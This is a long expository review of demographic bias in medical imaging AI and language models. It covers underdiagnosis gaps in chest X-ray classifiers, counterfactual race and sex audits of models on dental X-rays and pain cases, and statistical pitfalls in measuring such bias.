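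CheXzero's features contain information about patients' sex, age and race, though nobody trained it to recognize these groups. Yang and colleagues froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its features. The classifier identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94 and Black patients with 0.78. Three radiologists did worse on age and barely better than guessing on race, but they had no practice at the task, while the classifier had labelled examples to learn from.

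A model can use race to diagnose disease only if its features contain information about race, but finding that information does not prove that the model uses it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Suppose a model has two features, *a* and *b*, and scores disease as *a* + *b*, while a patient's race depends on *a* − *b*. A new classifier trained on the same features could recover race perfectly. But the sum can be completely unrelated to the difference, so the disease score need not carry any information about race.

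Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, came closer to testing whether models use demographic information. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings. The more accurately a model's features predicted a patient's group, the larger its underdiagnosis gap tended to be. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "No Finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax. Training settings could have affected both quantities, so the correlations are only suggestive. Changing the training method gave better evidence. Standard models missed enlarged hearts 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. Methods that penalize features for revealing the group, or that give more weight to the group with the worst results, could close this gap with little loss of AUROC. Age information therefore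 probably affects the models' answers, at least for this condition.

### Equal ranking with unequal errors

Two invented groups illustrate the trade-off between underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis. A model gives every radiograph a score for effusion and reports an effusion when the score is above 1. In group A, scores average 0 for patients without an effusion and 2 for patients with one. In group B, the averages are 0.5 and 2.5. In both groups, the scores of patients with and without an effusion follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1.

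| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score without an effusion | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average score with an effusion | 2 | 2.5 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate at threshold 1 | 16% | 31% |
| Sensitivity at threshold 1 | 84% | 93% |

The AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then

AUROC = Φ(2/√2) = 0.92

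for both groups. The error rates depend on where the threshold falls in each group's curves. For group B, it is only 0.5 above the average healthy score, and 1 − Φ(0.5) is 31%. Group A has more missed effusions and group B more false alarms, so which group is worse off depends on which error does more harm. Raising group B's threshold to 1.5 would give both groups the same error rates. (Whether to set thresholds by group is a question for the section on remedies.)

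Changing the threshold cannot correct a real difference in how well the model ranks patients in each group. If the averages in group A were only 1.5 standard deviations apart, the group's AUROC would be 0.86, and no threshold would give both a sensitivity of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. The threshold halfway between the averages would give 77% and 23%.

Glocker and colleagues' results were much closer to the first case. They trained a standard network to detect disease and chose a threshold for each label that gave a 20% false positive rate overall. The table shows their results on MIMIC-CXR, both on the original test set and on one resampled so that race groups had similar ages and disease rates. For "No Finding", sensitivity is the share of healthy patients called healthy, and the false positive rate is the underdiagnosis rate.

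| Label | Patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Sensitivity, resampled | False positive rate, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding | White | 0.85 | 75% | 19% | 74% | 20% |
| No Finding | Black | 0.85 | 80% | 25% | 77% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion | White | 0.89 | 84% | 22% | 85% | 22% |
| Pleural effusion | Black | 0.91 | 79% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

The network distinguished sick from healthy patients at least as well among Black patients as among white patients, but it tended to score Black patients as healthier. It therefore wrongly cleared a larger share of sick Black patients and missed more of their effusions, while raising fewer false alarms. Resampling nearly removed the "No Finding" gap, so differences in age and disease rates probably caused most of it. The effusion gap hardly changed and needs another explanation.

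### What shifts the scores

**Disease rates.** A difference in how common a disease is does not by itself change sensitivity or the false positive rate, because the first counts only patients with the disease and the second only those without it. It matters when the model can tell the groups apart. A well-calibrated model combines the evidence in the image with how common the disease is:

log-odds of disease = log-odds in the group + weight of the image evidence

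Suppose that, in the invented example, effusions affect 10% of group A and 23% of group B. The log-odds of effusion are then about 1 higher in group B. Log-odds scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2, so group B's scores are half a standard deviation higher. A model that used group membership correctly under probability theory would therefore produce the error rates in the table, and making those rates equal would make its probabilities less accurate for at least one group. Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed this conflict in their "No Finding" models, where those with smaller error gaps between age groups tended to have larger calibration gaps (correlation −0.85).

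Disease rates differ between patient groups in the data. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022), a reply to the 2021 study, reports that 7% to 9% of CheXpert images of women over 40 are labelled "No Finding", depending on race. For women under 40, the share is 15% for white, 14% for Asian and 21% for Black patients. A model that detects age from the image will more readily label a young woman healthy. That is usually right, but it makes the model more likely to miss disease in young women who are ill.

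If doctors underdiagnose a group, their reports, and the labels taken from them, will record some sick patients as healthy. Suppose 100 patients in group B have an effusion and doctors overlooked 20 of them. A model that misses the same 20 gets a perfect score, while one that finds all 100 is marked as having 20 false positives. Bernhardt and colleagues point out that the 2021 study had this weakness because its test images came from the same sources as its training images, so it could have made an unfair model look fair or a fair model look unfair.

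This objection makes the 2021 results harder to interpret, but it doesn't account for them. If doctors had overlooked disease in Black patients, an accurate model would seem to overdiagnose those patients, but the study found underdiagnosis.

Errors by the labelling software are another possible cause. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 as low as 0.76 for the "No Finding" label against radiologists' annotations. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, an abstract for the 2025 meeting of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained classifiers on 243,331 MIMIC-CXR images, once with CheXpert's rule-based labels and once with labels that a language model extracted from the reports. The gap between Black and white patients was 6.6 to 8.5 points with the rule-based labels and 5.4 to 6.8 with the language model's, a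 reduction of 18% to 24%. Age gaps fell by 35% to 46%. Poor labels therefore seem to account for part of the gap, though the abstract doesn't separate their effect on training from their effect on evaluation.

Staff usually take X-rays from back to front when patients can stand, and from front to back with a portable machine when patients are too ill to stand. The view is therefore a clue to how sick a patient is, and the mix of views can differ between groups. Lotter reduced an underdiagnosis gap between race groups by setting a separate threshold for each view, which doesn't require knowing the patient's race.

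Moving a model to another hospital can also create a gap in error rates. One of Yang, Zhang and colleagues' models had almost identical "No Finding" false positive rates for women and men at Stanford, where it was trained. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Which model has smaller gaps can also depend on the hospital. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional classifier on the Boston test images but generally larger ones on the other four collections.

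### A test of 117 chest X-ray models

Most of this evidence came from a few types of network. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested whether the pattern holds more generally. They froze nine public image encoders, including BiomedCLIP's, and trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features for each of 13 chest findings, which produced 117 models. Each model used the same threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of cases in a validation set. Data on race were available for two hospitals, the sources of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

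| Race differences within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in sensitivity | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |
| Gap expected by chance | 4 points | 3 points |

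Each gap is the difference between the race groups with the highest and lowest rates. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 models showed a significant AUROC difference by race. The race groups came from the two hospitals in very different proportions, so a difference between hospitals could be mistaken for a difference between races.

False positive rates and sensitivity also moved together across groups, as they would if the scores had shifted. On MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest false positive rate also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 models, about twice as many as expected by chance. Among patients under 40, the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for white patients, and the median sensitivity was 50% and 70%, respectively. These figures closely match the invented example. If the scores follow bell curves, Hispanic patients'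 scores were about half a standard deviation lower than white patients' by either measure, and the AUROC was about 0.79 in both groups.

The encoder made little difference to the gap. The median gap was 9 points for the public encoders, 10 for encoders trained on equal numbers of images from each race category, and 9 for an encoder with random, untrained weights. Better pretraining is therefore unlikely to remove the gap. Age and view did not fully explain the gap either. When the researchers compared patients of similar age, with the same view, in the same hospital, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant race difference in false positive rate.

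The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of equal ranking than they appear. An AUROC depends on the relatively few images that show the finding, so it is harder to estimate than a false positive rate. On MIMIC-CXR, the typical model would have needed an AUROC gap of about 0.08 to reach significance, even before correction for multiple tests. Lotfinia and colleagues checked the test by shuffling race among patients and then degrading the scores of the smallest group. When this produced a median gap of 0.042, the test detected it only 25% of the time. Many of the models could therefore have moderate differences in ranking between groups.

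Tests for gaps between groups usually treat each image as a separate patient, but many patients have several X-rays, and counting them separately makes chance differences look real. When race labels were shuffled at random, a test that counted images found a "significant" difference in false positive rate 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%. Sixteen of 21 differences in earlier chest X-ray studies remained significant after a correction for repeated images, so this problem probably doesn't explain most published gaps.

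Within hospitals, AUROC differed significantly by age in 64 of the 117 models, so changing thresholds would not be enough to make those models equally accurate for all ages. AUROC rarely differed by sex, and most of the differences were in detecting enlarged hearts on PadChest, where the models did slightly better in women. Error rates also differed by insurance, but most of those differences were no longer significant among patients of similar age.

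### Opposite meanings of a false positive

Lotfinia and colleagues' false positives are false alarms, because a positive call means disease. In a second 2025 SIIM abstract, *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize *normal* images, so a false positive is an abnormal X-ray called normal. They therefore call the false positive rate underdiagnosis and the false negative rate overdiagnosis. Khosravi and colleagues measure the same kind of error with "No Finding" but don't use the word underdiagnosis. Putting the false positive gaps from all three studies in one table would mix false alarms with missed diagnoses.

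Chavoshi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million X-rays using the features of three models, including CheXagent. The largest gaps were between age groups, up to 28 points in underdiagnosis and 30 in overdiagnosis. Age differences remained even when a stronger classifier raised CheXagent's AUROC on frontal images from 0.87 to 0.97. They conclude that demographic information in the features influences the classification, but gaps alone can't establish that, for the reasons Glocker and colleagues gave.

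### Skin and retina

Lotfinia and colleagues also tested eight models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign and eight that use retinal images to detect glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. They grouped skin by the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (very pale) to type VI (very dark). They found no significant difference in AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate by skin type for the skin lesion models, or by race or ethnicity for the glaucoma models.

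The skin and retinal tests are weak evidence that the models work equally well for everyone. The skin test had 2,394 images of skin types I and II but only 689 of types V and VI, and an AUROC gap had to reach about 0.07 to count as significant. A melanoma detector could therefore be noticeably worse on dark skin without the test showing a significant difference. The retinal test had 104 Hispanic patients, and the gap had to reach nearly 0.10.

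The tests found large differences by age. The median gap in false positive rate between age groups was 32 percentage points for skin images and 42 for retinal images. Seven of the eight skin models also differed in sensitivity between men and women. None of the retinal models differed significantly by sex, but *Evaluate underdiagnosis and overdiagnosis bias of deep learning model* (2023) reports that a glaucoma model produced more false positives and more false negatives in women and in people under 60. That study used a single dataset, and an increase in both types of error would suggest that the model was worse at separating diseased from healthy eyes in these groups, not that it scored them all higher or lower.

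Doctors can show the same pattern as the models. Lotfinia and colleagues reanalysed nine published studies, one of which included dermatologists' results by patient group. The dermatologists' error rates differed significantly between groups in all four comparisons, but their AUROC did not differ significantly in either of the two comparisons made.

### Models that write text

Lotfinia and colleagues studied models that only gave scores, but their results are relevant to models that write reports, because those models start from similar image features. LLaVA-Med, for example, uses features from BiomedCLIP. If the features make an effusion look less likely in one group, the language model's input has the same bias.

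The effect on written reports is harder to predict because they have no threshold that a hospital can adjust. The model does have one in effect, since it mentions an effusion only when that wording is probable enough. If it gives lower scores to one group's images, that group's reports should contain fewer fabricated findings and more omissions. More of both would suggest that the model reads the group's images less accurately.

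*EQPO* (2025) reports one set of results for MedGemma that illustrates the second case. On CheXpert images, the model's sensitivity ranged from 30% to 36% across four age groups, and its false positive rate ranged from 13% to 17%. The group with the highest sensitivity also had the lowest false positive rate, which a shift in scores cannot produce. As with the classifiers, age seems to affect how well the model reads the image.

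Text-writing systems can also introduce differences after they encode the image. The prompt may state the patient's race or sex, which the next section covers. Some newer systems are agents, in which a language model uses separate tools to classify or measure what is in an X-ray. *DUCX* (2026) divides the gaps in such agents into three parts: which tools the agent uses for different groups, how it moves from one tool to the next, and how the language model reasons about the results. Adjusting the threshold of a classifier inside the agent would not correct a gap from any of those steps.

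## Whether a patient's stated race or sex changes the recommendation

Referral notes often open with a line such as "54-year-old Hispanic woman", and a model can respond to those words regardless of what the radiograph shows. A counterfactual audit tests for this by changing only the patient's stated demographic group.

The audit compares the model's answers only with each other, so it doesn't show which of two differing answers is better, and a model that undertreats everyone equally will pass. It also measures only the model's response to the text, because any signs of race or sex in the image stay the same in every version. Checking for unequal error rates on real patients therefore requires a separate test.

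### 705 dental X-rays

The largest audit of this kind to use medical images comes from dentistry. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) sent 705 panoramic X-rays, which show all the teeth at once, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. Each X-ray came with the same invented patient, a privately insured 42-year-old non-smoker who had had pain at the back of the mouth for three weeks, made worse by chewing, heat and cold.

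Each case had 12 versions. Ten combined five labels for race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Middle Eastern) with two for sex. In another, the race and sex fields read "Not stated", and in the last, the fields were missing. With three models, that made 25,380 requests. For each request, the model filled in a form that included a diagnosis, the invasiveness of the treatment (from 1 for monitoring to 5 for extraction or surgery) and the prognosis (from 1 for excellent to 5 for hopeless).

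All three models' average recommendations changed with the label. The table shows the statistically significant differences for two of the outcomes. A higher prognosis score means a worse outlook.

| Model | Invasiveness, compared with white patients | Prognosis, compared with white patients | Women compared with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black +0.026 | None | Invasiveness −0.015, prognosis +0.014 |
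| GPT-5.4 | Hispanic +0.052 | None | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Black +0.016, Asian +0.017, Middle Eastern +0.013 | Black +0.055, Asian −0.029 | Invasiveness −0.010, prognosis −0.043 |

The largest of these shifts is less than 6% of one step on the scale. Recommendations change only in whole steps, so an average shift of +0.052 means that GPT-5.4 moved roughly one extra Hispanic patient in 19 up a step, for example from a filling to a root canal, or one in 38 up two steps.

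The race differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Saravi and colleagues tested at most 60 of them on the five scaled outcomes at a 1% significance threshold, so fewer than one would be expected to be significant by chance. At least 13 were, all with p-values below 0.001. Some of these may share a cause, since Claude reported higher confidence for all four other groups than for white patients, which could be a single response to the word "white". The audit also didn't test an irrelevant label, such as eye colour, to measure how much any added detail would change the answers.

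The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the shifts could have made the recommendations better or worse. The models also seem to have read the X-rays poorly regardless of the patient's stated race or sex. With race and sex "Not stated", Gemini gave an impacted tooth as the main diagnosis for 85% of the X-rays and GPT-5.4 for 84%, while Claude did so for only 3% and diagnosed deep decay in 82%. Agreement on the diagnosis was close to chance for every pair of models (κ between 0.01 and 0.16). Even Gemini and GPT-5.4, which both usually diagnosed an impacted tooth, differed on which X-rays were the exceptions.

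The dataset allows a rough check because experts had marked an impacted tooth in 36% of its X-rays and deep decay in 46%. Gemini therefore diagnosed an impacted tooth in at least 49% of X-rays where the experts had marked none, and Claude diagnosed deep decay in at least 36% where they had marked none. The invented patient's pain fits deep decay, so Claude may have based its diagnosis on the text rather than the X-ray. The clinic's choice of model would matter far more to a patient than the stated race or sex.

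The two versions without a race or sex also gave different results from each other. The table compares how often an answer changed when the researchers deleted the "Not stated" fields and when they filled them in.

| Model and output | Fields deleted | Race and sex filled in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, invasiveness | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4, confidence | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, invasiveness | 5.2% | 3.8% |
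| Claude Sonnet 4.6, invasiveness | 2.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prognosis | 5.2% | 6.2% |

Deleting two uninformative fields changed GPT-5.4's treatment score more often than stating the patient's race and sex did. Reporting only that race and sex altered 8% of its treatment scores would therefore be misleading, though accurate. Saravi and colleagues do not report running an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how many of the changes in either column are due to the model's inconsistency. The average shifts in the earlier table are better evidence, because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

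### Audits without images

The best-known audit, published by Omar, Soffer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, used only text and found much larger differences. The team gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social description, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarizes the results. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients described as having a high income. These patterns held after correction for the number of statistical tests.

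A more recent text audit, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), covers pain, where there is good reason to expect bias. No scan or blood test measures pain, and doctors in the United States have long given Black and Hispanic patients less treatment for it than white patients. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and various open models. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient was a white, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, and the prompt either stated the patient's race and sex or implied them through a name.

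None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correction for the whole set of tests. Under a weaker correction within each model, six were significant, and all six favoured Black patients, with higher pain ratings or more offers of opioids.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists unless the study could have detected one. Young and Matthews therefore also tested for equivalence, checking whether the plausible range for a difference lay entirely within a chosen margin. On the clinician-written cases, every difference in pain rating was within about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, which is good evidence that these models rated pain almost equally on average. The results for opioids were less precise. The margin had to be 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often the models offered an opioid.

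As with the dental X-rays, the choice of model mattered much more than the patient's stated race or sex. For the same white male patients, Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher opioid dose in 6% of responses and Llama 3.2 3B in 93%.

The study also shows how easily an audit can miss bias or find bias that isn't there. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models repeated that number in 61–100% of their responses. An audit built on those cases would have found equal ratings across groups because the models were copying a number instead of assessing pain. Later, Gemma 3 seemed to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for white men. Most of the gap came from one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker, while ratings for the other, Todd Walsh, were in line with those for the other groups. With only one name per group, the researchers might have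 reported the effect of a name as a racial difference.

The two text audits do not contradict each other. Omar and colleagues tested older models on broader decisions and included labels such as homelessness and income, while the pain audit covered only race and sex and asked for short answers in a fixed format. Young and Matthews suggest that training has made newer models careful when a prompt states a patient's race, but they did not test this.

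### Telling an effect from noise

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a race and sex to medical exam questions and found that 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. The paper does not report how often answers would change for reasons unrelated to race or sex. If a question did not open with an age, the added text also described the patient as 45 years old, even when the case was about a newborn. Some answers may have changed appropriately because the patient's age was different.

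Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured that floor. They ran 16 written cases ten times each through a model identified by the software as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. In a small pilot, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, which looks like bias until one learns that repeating the original description changed 5. (A wording error in one step affected both counts.)

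The relation between the floor and the flip rate is exact for yes/no decisions. Suppose a model recommends a follow-up scan with probability p when the prompt says the patient is white and q when it says the patient is Black. The audit takes one answer for each. They differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If the researchers instead run the same prompt twice, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the white patient and 2q(1 − q) for the Black patient. The average of these two floors is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², so

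flip rate = average floor + (q − p)²

With p = 0.30 and q = 0.40, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. Adding the squared change, 0.10² = 0.01, gives an expected flip rate of 0.46.

This model recommends the scan for a third more patients when they are described as Black, yet the flip rate is only one percentage point above the floor. In an audit of 1,000 such cases, chance typically moves the number of flips by about 16 in either direction, enough to hide the 10 extra flips. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence of fairness. If the researchers measured the floor only for the patient described as Black, the flip rate (46%) would be below the floor (48%) despite the real effect.

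The direction of the flips is much more informative. Of the 1,000 cases, about 280 would get the scan only when the patient is described as Black and about 180 only when described as white. If the label made no difference, each of these 460 flips would be equally likely to go either way, so we would expect 230 in each direction, with a typical deviation of about 11. A deviation of 50 would be very strong evidence of an effect. This comparison is McNemar's test, which needs only one answer per case for each label.

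The signed test can still miss effects that cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits of 300 cases. When the label raised the probability of an action by 10 percentage points in every case, the test detected the effect 94% of the time. When the label raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the test detected the effect only 5% of the time, although the flip rates were almost the same (12.2% and 11.7%). A label might make a model more likely to order scans for one disease and less likely for another. To detect such opposing effects, researchers would have to run each case many times with each label. Small audits can miss even a consistent effect; with 50 cases, the test detected the 10-point increase only 15% of the time.

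Researchers often try to remove the noise by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable word. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own computer stopped changing their answers, but a model on a commercial service still changed 2.3% of its decisions.

Setting the temperature to 0 changes what an audit can detect. If the answer is a single word, a model with a 30% chance of recommending the scan for one patient and a 40% chance for the other will output "no" for both every time, which hides the difference. If the chances are 49% and 51%, the model will give the two patients different answers every time. The dental study used temperature 0, so its results may not apply to a product that uses another setting.

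Omar and colleagues reran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that totals can stay stable while individual cases flip. Such flips matter when measuring a flip rate, but they matter less for Omar and colleagues' main results, which compare overall rates between groups.

In the pain audit, changing the patient's identity altered an answer slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. This small excess could hide a larger effect, because shifting the probability of a "yes" by 7 percentage points in every yes/no case would produce an excess of about that size (0.07² is about 0.005). The signed average changes in pain ratings are better evidence. They were close to zero, although effects in opposite directions could have cancelled out across cases.

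### Ten significant results out of 216

An audit that makes many comparisons can also produce false alarms. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave 286 published radiology cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied the patient's race and sex and supplied either the images or a written description of the findings. Unlike the dental study, this one measured accuracy, with three radiologists checking whether each diagnosis was right. GPT-5 was correct for 81–82% of cases with written findings but only 48–51% with the images.

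The researchers compared accuracy between pairs of race groups 216 times and found ten significant differences at the 5% level. They also compared men with women 72 times and found four. They conclude that the models "exhibited racial and sex biases".

At the 5% level, about one comparison in 20 will be significant by chance even if race and sex make no difference. That is about 11 comparisons for race (216 × 0.05 = 10.8) and about four for sex (72 × 0.05 = 3.6). The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold for race to about 0.0002. The smallest p-value for race was 0.02, so none of the race results would meet it. Horiuchi and colleagues chose not to correct because their analysis was exploratory and they did not want to miss anything, but they acknowledge that this could overstate the bias.

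Six of the ten race results came from one setting, in which the models received images of female patients and a basic prompt. Chance would have produced about one there, so this cluster looks like the best evidence of bias. But the six results come from just three unusual accuracy figures:

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49.3% | **48.4%** | 51.0% | 51.0% | Black with Hispanic, Black with white |
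| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | **24.1%** | 25.4% | 26.2% | 25.9% | Asian with Hispanic, Asian with white |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.3% | 25.8% | **28.9%** | 25.4% | Hispanic with Black, Hispanic with white |

The unusual figure belongs to a different group each time, and Gemini's is high. Gemini's 28.9% for Hispanic women also accounts for one of the four sex differences, because the figure for Hispanic men was 25.8%. A single unusual figure can therefore produce three significant results. Because the comparisons overlap, the actual number of false alarms can vary more than it would for independent tests, although the expected number is still about 11.

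Horiuchi and colleagues report that Black patients had the lower accuracy in four of the ten significant race comparisons, more than any other group. An even split among four groups would give each group two or three, so this count is very weak evidence that accuracy is worse for Black patients.

The results are consistent with chance, but they do not show that the models are unbiased. The significant race differences ranged from 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points, so the study would probably have missed a true gap of one point. The cases were also online before the models' training data ended. If a model had memorized the published diagnosis, the patient's stated race would probably have little effect on its answer, which could hide a bias that would affect new patients.

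### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Horiuchi and colleagues tried three prompts and suggest that asking the model to think step by step may reduce bias. Each prompt had 96 race and sex comparisons, about five of which would be significant by chance. Ten were significant with the basic prompt, four with a prompt that asked the model to repeat its diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, and none with the step-by-step prompt.

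If the 96 comparisons were independent, the chance of finding no significant results would be less than 1%. Because they overlap, clusters of significant results and long runs without any are both more likely. The researchers also tried three prompts, which gave them three chances of a striking result.

Counting significant results doesn't test whether the gaps became smaller, because two comparisons with almost the same gap can have p-values of 0.04 and 0.06. The odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.85 to 1.19 with the basic prompt and from 0.89 to 1.12 with the step-by-step prompt. The second range is a little narrower, but the study did not test the change directly.

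Young and Matthews came closer to a direct test by running the same models with their built-in reasoning on and off, or at high and low effort. Reasoning changed how the models treated everyone. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often with reasoning on. But reasoning rarely changed the differences between groups, and the only such change that remained significant after correction was a 0.21-point fall in DeepSeek's pain ratings for men with Black names relative to men with white names. Four of the six differences in favour of Black patients came from models with reasoning on, so reasoning did not make the models ignore race. Built-in reasoning is not the same as an instruction in the prompt, but these results give little reason to expect that the instruction would remove bias.

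### When race, sex or age should change the answer

A recommendation should sometimes change with the patient's age or sex. A lung nodule is more worrying at 70 than at 20, and a doctor may need to rule out pregnancy before ordering an abdominal CT. Horiuchi and colleagues excluded 44 of their original 330 cases because the diseases occurred only or mainly in one sex, so swapping the patient's sex would have made the cases implausible.

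A patient's group matters to a diagnosis to the extent that the disease is more common in that group, and it should matter less as other evidence builds up. Suppose a disease affects 2% of one group and 1% of another. If a scan shows a sign that is ten times as likely in people with the disease as in those without it, the probability of disease rises to 17% in the first group and 9% in the second, which could justify doing tests in a different order. If a biopsy then gives a result that is 1,000 times as likely in people with the disease, the probability based on only the biopsy and the group is 95% or 91%, and both patients need the same treatment.

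Race is usually a stand-in for something a doctor could check directly. Sickle cell disease is more common among Black Americans, so race may reasonably affect how soon a doctor thinks of it in a patient with unexplained severe pain. Once a blood test has confirmed or excluded the disease, race adds nothing to the diagnosis. One of Young and Matthews's cases was a patient in a sickle cell crisis whose diagnosis was already in the notes, so the patient's race gave no reason to change the pain relief. Excluding that case did not change the conclusions of their first study.

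Claude's worse dental prognosis for Black patients is harder to defend, because the invented patient had private insurance, did not smoke and had the same X-ray under every label. The model may have reflected a real statistic, since Black adults in the United States lose more teeth than white adults. But they also have more unmet need for dental care, so lowering the prognosis would mean treating the results of poor access to care as a fact about this patient's teeth. A clinician who trusted the prognosis might give up sooner on a tooth that could be saved.

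Bellibatlu and colleagues propose listing, before an audit, which differences would be acceptable and in which direction. For patients with limited English, they allow more referrals and earlier follow-up, but not fewer referrals or later follow-up. They allow no differences in pain relief or urgency based on insurance. They leave age off the list because hospitals both underestimate how ill older patients are and overtreat people near the end of life, so an exemption in either direction could excuse a real harm. Specifying the direction is sensible, since a blanket exemption for limited English would also excuse a model that referred those patients less often. The researchers made these choices themselves, and clinicians have not yet reviewed them.

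*Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 2,000 simulated patient questions about radiology reports, with and without the patient's age, sex, race and insurance. Adding these details made inadequate answers slightly more likely (odds ratio 1.11, p = 0.044). About 9% of answers were inadequate overall, so the increase was roughly one percentage point. Shin and colleagues attribute it to stereotyping, but they added all four details at once and did not swap one group for another, so the answers may have worsened simply because the prompts included information the models didn't need.

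## Errors in generated reports, compared across patient groups

To find out whether a model's reports contain more errors for some patient groups than others, researchers need real images from each group and a count of what the model invented and left out. No published study appears to have counted invented disease separately for each group. Several have compared report quality by sex, age or race, but most used scores that can differ between groups even when the model is equally accurate for them.

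### How equal accuracy can produce unequal errors

Wang and Li found that models most often fabricate common findings. Such models should fabricate more in groups where those findings are rarer, because more patients in those groups lack them.

Suppose a model looks for ten findings. In both groups, it reports 70% of the findings that are present and 10% of those that are absent. Patients in group A have four of the ten findings on average, and patients in group B have one. For 100 patients in each group, the counts are:

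| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Findings present | 400 | 100 |
| Correctly reported | 280 | 70 |
| Omitted | 120 | 30 |
| Fabricated | 60 | 90 |
| All errors | 180 | 120 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Reports for group B contain 50% more fabricated findings than reports for group A, while reports for group A contain four times as many omissions. If group A were older patients and group B younger ones, younger patients would have more unnecessary follow-up scans and older patients would have more missed disease.

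No study has tested this inference on written reports. It also assumes that the model invents findings equally readily in both groups, which was not true of the classifiers that Lotfinia and colleagues tested. If a model reported findings less readily in the healthier group, the gap in fabricated findings could shrink or reverse.

### Why report scores can mislead

F1 makes the example model look much worse for group B, although the model is equally accurate in both groups and makes fewer errors in B. A hallucination rate that includes omissions can instead make a model look better for the healthier group. In HalluCXR, BiomedCLIP's rate was far lower on normal images than overall, so the same model would have a lower rate in a group with more normal X-rays.

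Scores based on matching words also depend on how much the radiologist wrote. ROUGE, a common one, measures how much of the reference text the draft reproduces. If the draft and the reference are both "Small left pleural effusion", all four words match and the score is 1. If the reference also includes "Right lung clear. Normal heart size. No pneumothorax", only four of its 12 words match and the score falls to 0.33, even though the draft is just as accurate.

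In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in AI-Based Medical Text Generation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested R2Gen, a small report-writing model from 2020, on 1,341 MIMIC-CXR cases. ROUGE scores tended to be lower when the reference report was longer (correlation −0.21), and CheXpert scores tended to be higher when the patient had more positive labels (correlation 0.26).

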